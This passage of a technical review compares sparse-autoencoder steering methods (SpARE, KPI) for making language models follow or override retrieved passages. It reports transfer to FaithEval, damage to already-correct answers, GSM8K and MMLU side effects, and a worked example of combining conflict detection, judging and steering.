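The SAEs for Llama-2-7B took about 1,200 GPU hours to train, and FIDES adds about 33 milliseconds per token. Ignoring differences in hardware and batching, FIDES would have to generate roughly 130 million tokens, or 13 million ten-token answers, before its extra time matched the SAEs' training time. For models with public SAEs, such as Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, no new training is needed, so steering with sparse features takes less compute than FIDES after far fewer tokens.

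CAA needs neither an SAE nor a second run of the model, and on Gemma-2-2B it did as well as any of the sparse methods.

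## Does the steering hold up on new data, and what does it damage?

Most of the success rates for SpARE and KPI come from the same datasets used to choose their features and settings. To be useful in practice, the settings must also work on other kinds of passages, and the edit must not change correct answers. Zhang and colleagues tested both requirements.

### Passages written to support a false answer

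The transfer test uses *FaithEval*, a benchmark of how well models stick to their context. Its counterfactual part, in Salesforce's *FaithEval Benchmark* collection, has about 1,000 items with passages that contradict common sense or accepted facts. *aiXamine* (2025), which includes FaithEval among its safety tests, gives the example of a passage stating that wood is magnetic. These passages are written entirely around the false answer, whereas NQ-Swap replaces the answer in an existing passage.

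Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on the whole counterfactual set, keeping the features and strengths they had chosen on NQ-Swap or Macnoise. The table shows the percentage of the time each model followed the passage.

| Model | Settings from | No steering | SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 51.7 | 22.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Macnoise | 51.7 | 20.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap | 48.0 | 13.1 | 60.9 |
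| Llama-3.1-8B | Macnoise | 48.0 | 11.1 | 60.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | NQ-Swap | 52.0 | 50.6 | 60.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Macnoise | 52.0 | 60.4 | 61.4 |

KPI improves every score by 6 to 13 points. With 1,000 items, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. SpARE makes both Llama models much worse. On Gemma, SpARE has almost no effect with the NQ-Swap settings but helps nearly as much as KPI with the Macnoise settings.

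SpARE was supposed to push Llama-3-8B toward the passage, but with the NQ-Swap settings it ruined at least 57% of the answers the model had been taking from the passage. The figure is higher if SpARE also corrected some of the other answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report what the model answered instead. If it answered from memory, the features would have the opposite of their intended effect on these passages. If it produced nonsense, the edit was probably too strong or in the wrong place.

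The choice of layers is one possible reason for the difference between models. Zhang and colleagues ran SpARE on layers 13 to 16 of both Llama models, which have 32 layers, but on six of the layers from 23 to 31 in Gemma, which has 42. KPI edits the Llama models mostly in later layers than SpARE does. Running SpARE in KPI's layers on FaithEval would show how much the choice of layers matters.

### Answers that were already right

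Steering toward the passage should change nothing if the model already gives the passage's answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap, where SpARE did about as well as in-context learning and better than the other methods that edit hidden states.

These results appear only in a plot, but the main results on Macnoise imply a minimum for the share of context answers that SpARE preserved. Llama-3-8B gave the context answer to 69.4% of questions without steering and to 92.2% with SpARE. Even if SpARE corrected all of the other 30.6%, the remaining 61.6 points must come from questions that already got the context answer, so SpARE preserved at least about 89% of those answers. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 80% for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On FaithEval, by contrast, SpARE with the Macnoise settings preserved at most 39% of Llama-3-8B's context answers.

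All of these questions contain a conflict. In ordinary use, the passage and the model's memory will often agree, which makes steering unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues tested this case on sets of 200 questions that the models almost always answered correctly without steering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | NQ-Swap, Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap, Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap, Gemma-2-9B | Macnoise, Llama-3-8B | Macnoise, Llama-3.1-8B | Macnoise, Gemma-2-9B |
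|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 99.8 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SpARE | 88.2 | 84.5 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 95.3 |
| KPI | 95.0 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 95.5 |

On average, SpARE loses about 15 points and KPI loses 3. The worst case is Gemma on NQ-Swap, where SpARE turns nearly a quarter of the correct answers into wrong ones, even though both the passage and the model's memory support the right answer.

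SpARE does little damage to Gemma with the Macnoise settings. In the main test, the same settings corrected only 43% of the answers that had ignored the passage, SpARE's lowest score. They may produce a weaker edit, which could also explain why they transferred to FaithEval.

These losses matter because a system that steers every prompt would also steer the ones that don't need it. Suppose a share $p$ of the questions have a correct passage that the model would ignore, and that the passage and memory agree on the rest. Steering then increases the number of correct answers only if

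$$p \times \text{gain} > (1-p)\times \text{loss}.$$

For Gemma with the NQ-Swap settings, SpARE gains 68.8 points on the first group and loses 23.2 on the second, so $p$ has to be above 25%. KPI gains 78.7 points and loses 0.8, so $p$ only has to be above about 1%. Across all six settings, the threshold is between 9% and 26% for SpARE and between 1% and 6% for KPI. Even on NQ-Swap, where every test passage contradicts the dataset's original answer, Zhao and colleagues found that unsteered Gemma gave the memory answer only 26.3% of the time. In a system where most passages agree with the model's memory, that share would be much lower, so steering every prompt with SpARE would probably do more harm than good.

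Zhang and colleagues, who developed KPI, ran the comparison between the two methods and tuned SpARE themselves. For Gemma and Llama-3-8B, they kept the original value of $K$, searched again for the strength, and arrived at the same strengths that Zhao and colleagues had used to steer toward context. For Llama-3.1-8B, which is not in the original SpARE paper, they had to choose every setting.

They also reduced KPI's strength in some settings because the most effective values did more damage in the side-effect checks. They don't mention doing the same for SpARE, whose settings Zhao and colleagues had chosen only by how well they switched answers. A weaker SpARE edit might therefore do less damage, though it would probably also correct fewer answers. Plotting corrections against damage at several strengths for each method would be fairer than comparing them at one setting each.

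### Math problems and multiple-choice questions

Zhang and colleagues also looked for damage on two tests that don't involve retrieved passages. GSM8K consists of math word problems that usually take several steps. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers when the edit applies only to the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Settings from | No steering | SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
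| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 38.2 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Macnoise | 38.2 | 33.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap | 40.9 | 36.7 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Macnoise | 40.9 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | NQ-Swap | 62.6 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Macnoise | 62.6 | 53.0 | 61.0 |

Both methods lower every score. KPI clearly does less damage on Gemma, where it loses at most 1.6 points while SpARE loses up to 9.6. On the Llama models, KPI leads by between almost zero and 2.7 points, which could be noise because each score has a reported uncertainty of about 1.3 points.

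An edit to a single token can affect a long solution because later tokens still attend to that position, and small errors could add up. As a hypothetical example, if the edit gave each of five steps an additional 2% chance of going wrong, a score of 62.6% would fall to 56.6%. The features may also push the model to answer immediately, since both groups selected them on prompts where a short answer comes next. Comparing the lengths of steered and unsteered solutions would help distinguish these explanations.

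The second test, MMLU, has four-option multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare editing only the last token of the prompt with editing every token.

| Model | Settings from | No steering | SpARE, last token | KPI, last token | SpARE, every token | KPI, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 64.1 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 24.2 | 63.4 |
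| Llama-3-8B | Macnoise | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap | 64.4 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.3 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Macnoise | 64.4 | 64.3 | 64.2 | 30.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | NQ-Swap | 69.6 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 23.0 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Macnoise | 69.6 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 23.0 | 67.1 |

Editing the last token barely changes the scores, while editing every token with SpARE brings them close to the 25% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this difference, but it may come from how the test is scored. The usual test code for MMLU takes the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer, so only their order matters. Suppose the four letters have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 before the edit. If the edit adds 1.5 to each score, or subtracts 4, the answer is still A. Steering the model toward the prompt probably wouldn't favor one letter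 much, because all four options are in the prompt.

Editing every token also changes the hidden states at the words of the question and its options. The last token gets its information from those positions, so a large enough edit can stop the model from understanding the question. Zhang and colleagues report that models steered this way with SpARE produced fragments of web addresses.

The scores support this account of the scoring. If the test graded the model's text, a web address would be wrong on every question, and the score would be near zero instead of near 25%. Gemma also scores 22.95% with both sets of SpARE features. Two different edits are unlikely to give the same score by chance, so the steered model may have favored the same letter on every question.

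The unchanged MMLU scores are therefore weaker evidence that steering is harmless than they look. An edit could make the model worse at writing sentences without changing how it ranks the four answer letters. GSM8K is more informative because the model has to write out its solution, and even KPI does some damage there.

### Which source is right?

FaithEval counts an answer as correct if it follows the false passage, so when KPI raises Llama-3-8B's score from 51.7% to 58.1%, the model becomes more faithful to its context but less accurate about the world. Neither SpARE nor KPI can determine which source is right, though Zhao and colleagues suggest that another model could act as a critic.

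In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm a false passage can do in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of adding retrieved passages to a prompt. For each of 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, they used the most common misconception as the passage. One passage might claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. With an ordinary RAG prompt, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly.

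They also tested a prompt called Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD), which takes the model through five steps:

1. Give the answer that the passage supports.
2. Give the answer from memory.
3. Check whether the two answers differ.
4. If they do, find the claim that causes the conflict and judge whether it contradicts established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and give a final answer.

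CDD raised accuracy to 62.0%. The test is deliberately extreme, since a search system wouldn't usually return a single passage stating the most popular misconception. Chen and colleagues didn't ask these 500 questions without a passage, so it is unclear how much of the damage CDD undid.

Their larger test covers this gap. It has 2,250 questions, each with an original passage and a version that a language model altered, for instance by swapping a name or shifting a date. In a manual check of 50 examples of each kind of alteration, 92% were valid conflicts.

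| Prompt for Gemini-2.5-Flash | Accuracy, altered passages | Accuracy, original passages |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 44.7% | not applicable |
| Ordinary RAG | 63.0% | 84.9% |
| Told to override the passage if it conflicts with established facts | 73.5% | not reported |
| CDD | 78.1% | 67.2% |

CDD gains 15 points on the altered passages but loses almost 18 on the original ones, so it would give more correct answers than ordinary RAG only if more than 54% of the passages were false.

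Gemini also did better with an altered passage than with no passage. Chen and colleagues think this is because many alterations left other useful evidence in place. Steering toward memory to defend against misinformation could therefore reduce accuracy. If steering made the model rely on memory alone, it would be right about 44.7% of the time, less often than if it had read the altered passage normally. It is often better to reject one claim and keep the rest of the passage, but neither SpARE nor KPI can direct the model to do this.

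A model also doesn't always answer according to its written judgment. Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the steps and had the model give its final answer. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The accuracy of three Claude models hardly changed, although CDD had improved it by 2 to 5 points. The inserted sentence is partly an instruction, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the judgment. Still, the Claude results suggest that a system can't rely on a model to act on the decision it writes down. This could be a reason to steer the hidden state directly once something else has made the decision.

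### How the errors combine

A complete system would detect a conflict, judge which source is right and then steer the model toward that source. Its overall accuracy depends on all three stages, as the example below shows with invented numbers.

A system receives 1,000 questions. In 800 of them, the passage and memory agree and are correct. The other 200 contain a conflict, in which the passage is right 120 times and memory is right 80 times. The invented rates are:

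- Without steering, the model follows the passage in 70% of conflicts and its memory in the other 30%.
- The detector flags 90% of conflicts and 10% of the questions without one.
- The judge picks the right source in 80% of the conflicts it sees.
- Steering toward the passage produces the passage's answer 90% of the time, and steering toward memory produces the memory answer 60% of the time. Otherwise the model gives the other source's answer.
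- Steering spoils 5% of the answers to questions without a conflict.

Take the 80 questions where memory is right. The chance that all three stages succeed is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.432,$$

which gives 34.6 correct answers. Another 2.4 come from conflicts that the detector missed but the model got right anyway, and 1.4 come from cases where the judge chose the passage but steering failed. The total is about 38 out of 80, compared with 24 without steering.

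The same calculation for the other questions gives these totals:

| Rule | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 908 |
| Always steer toward the passage | 876 |
| Detect, judge and steer | 929 |
| Same, but the judge guesses at random | 902 |
| Same, but the detector is perfect | 936 |
| Same, but the judge is perfect | 947 |
| Same, but steering always produces the chosen source's answer in a conflict | 951 |

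With these rates, the full rule corrects a net 21 answers out of 1,000. It is better than doing nothing only if the judge is right more than 56% of the time. A perfect detector would add 7 more correct answers, fewer than a perfect judge or perfect control over the answer would add. This ranking could change with other rates, but a good detector can't make up for a judge that is no more accurate than chance.

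The example also assumes that the stages fail independently. If the same model acts as the judge, whatever would make it follow a persuasive false passage may also make it rate the passage as reliable, and the rule would then perform worse on those questions.

Chen and colleagues tried a simpler rule that only decides when to use CDD. They prompted Gemini to score whether the passage contradicted the model's current answer, and the system used CDD if the score was above 0.7. All the passages in this test were altered, but the rule chose CDD for only 30% of them. Its accuracy was 68.5%, barely above the 67.5% expected from choosing the same share at random. They picked the threshold by looking at 100 of the test examples and didn't try others, so a better one may exist.

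A detector that reads hidden states, like the probes of Zhao and colleagues, could use less compute, but it would have to detect the conflict before the edit. For Llama-3-8B, their conflict signal peaks at layer 14, whereas SpARE's edits begin at layer 13. The system would need a less accurate probe at an earlier layer, a second run of the model, or an edit that starts later.

It could also generate answers with and without the passage and compare them. But then it could return whichever answer the judge picked, without any steering. For short factual questions, this is a serious alternative to SpARE and KPI.

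### Longer answers, larger models and several passages

The main tests of SpARE and KPI use short answers and passages with a substituted answer. Zhang and colleagues limited the input in their datasets to 256 tokens, shorter than many retrieved documents. Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether SpARE would work for complex reasoning, questions that combine several facts, or long-form text.

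In long answers, the effect of editing one token may fade as the model keeps writing. Editing every token would sustain the effect, but the MMLU results show that doing so with SpARE's settings can break a model. KPI did much better on MMLU, although it still lowered Gemma's score by over 9 points with the NQ-Swap settings. An edit meant to last several paragraphs would probably need a different strength from one that only changes a name.

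Both methods also need suitable SAEs. KPI follows features from one layer to the next, so it needs SAEs for consecutive layers. Zhang and colleagues found no satisfactory set of SAEs for models with 70 billion or more parameters and considered training one too expensive. They expect KPI to work on larger models because steering with dense directions works on them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a larger model's SAEs would contain a small set of features as effective as Gemma's.

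More SAEs are now available for medium-sized models. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. However, there seem to be no published tests of KPI on these models, or of either SpARE or KPI on models trained to reason at length before answering. Outside researchers can't run these tests on models such as Gemini and Claude because they have no access to the hidden states.

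Features for reasoning may also be harder to identify. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features in layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B whose activity differed between reasoning text and other text. About half of those found with one of its datasets depended on context and not just on particular tokens. With help from a language model, the paper then tested 40 context-dependent features on examples designed to rule out other explanations, and none met the criteria for genuine reasoning behavior. The results show how easily a statistical comparison can select features that track something else. A search for conflict features in long reasoning would face the same risk, although the paper did not test steering or knowledge conflicts.

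Real search systems also return several passages, which may disagree or fail to answer the question. When they do, "follow the context" isn't a clear instruction. *aiXamine* explains that FaithEval has separate tasks for these cases. A model should answer "unknown" if the passage doesn't contain the answer, and report a conflict if the context contradicts itself. Zhang and colleagues tested only the counterfactual task, where the right response is always to follow the passage.

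Another benchmark, *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for improving how models use context, and includes irrelevant passages as well as supporting and conflicting ones. An irrelevant passage would be a hard test for SpARE and KPI, because a model steered toward the passage might take a name from it even though its memory contains the right answer.
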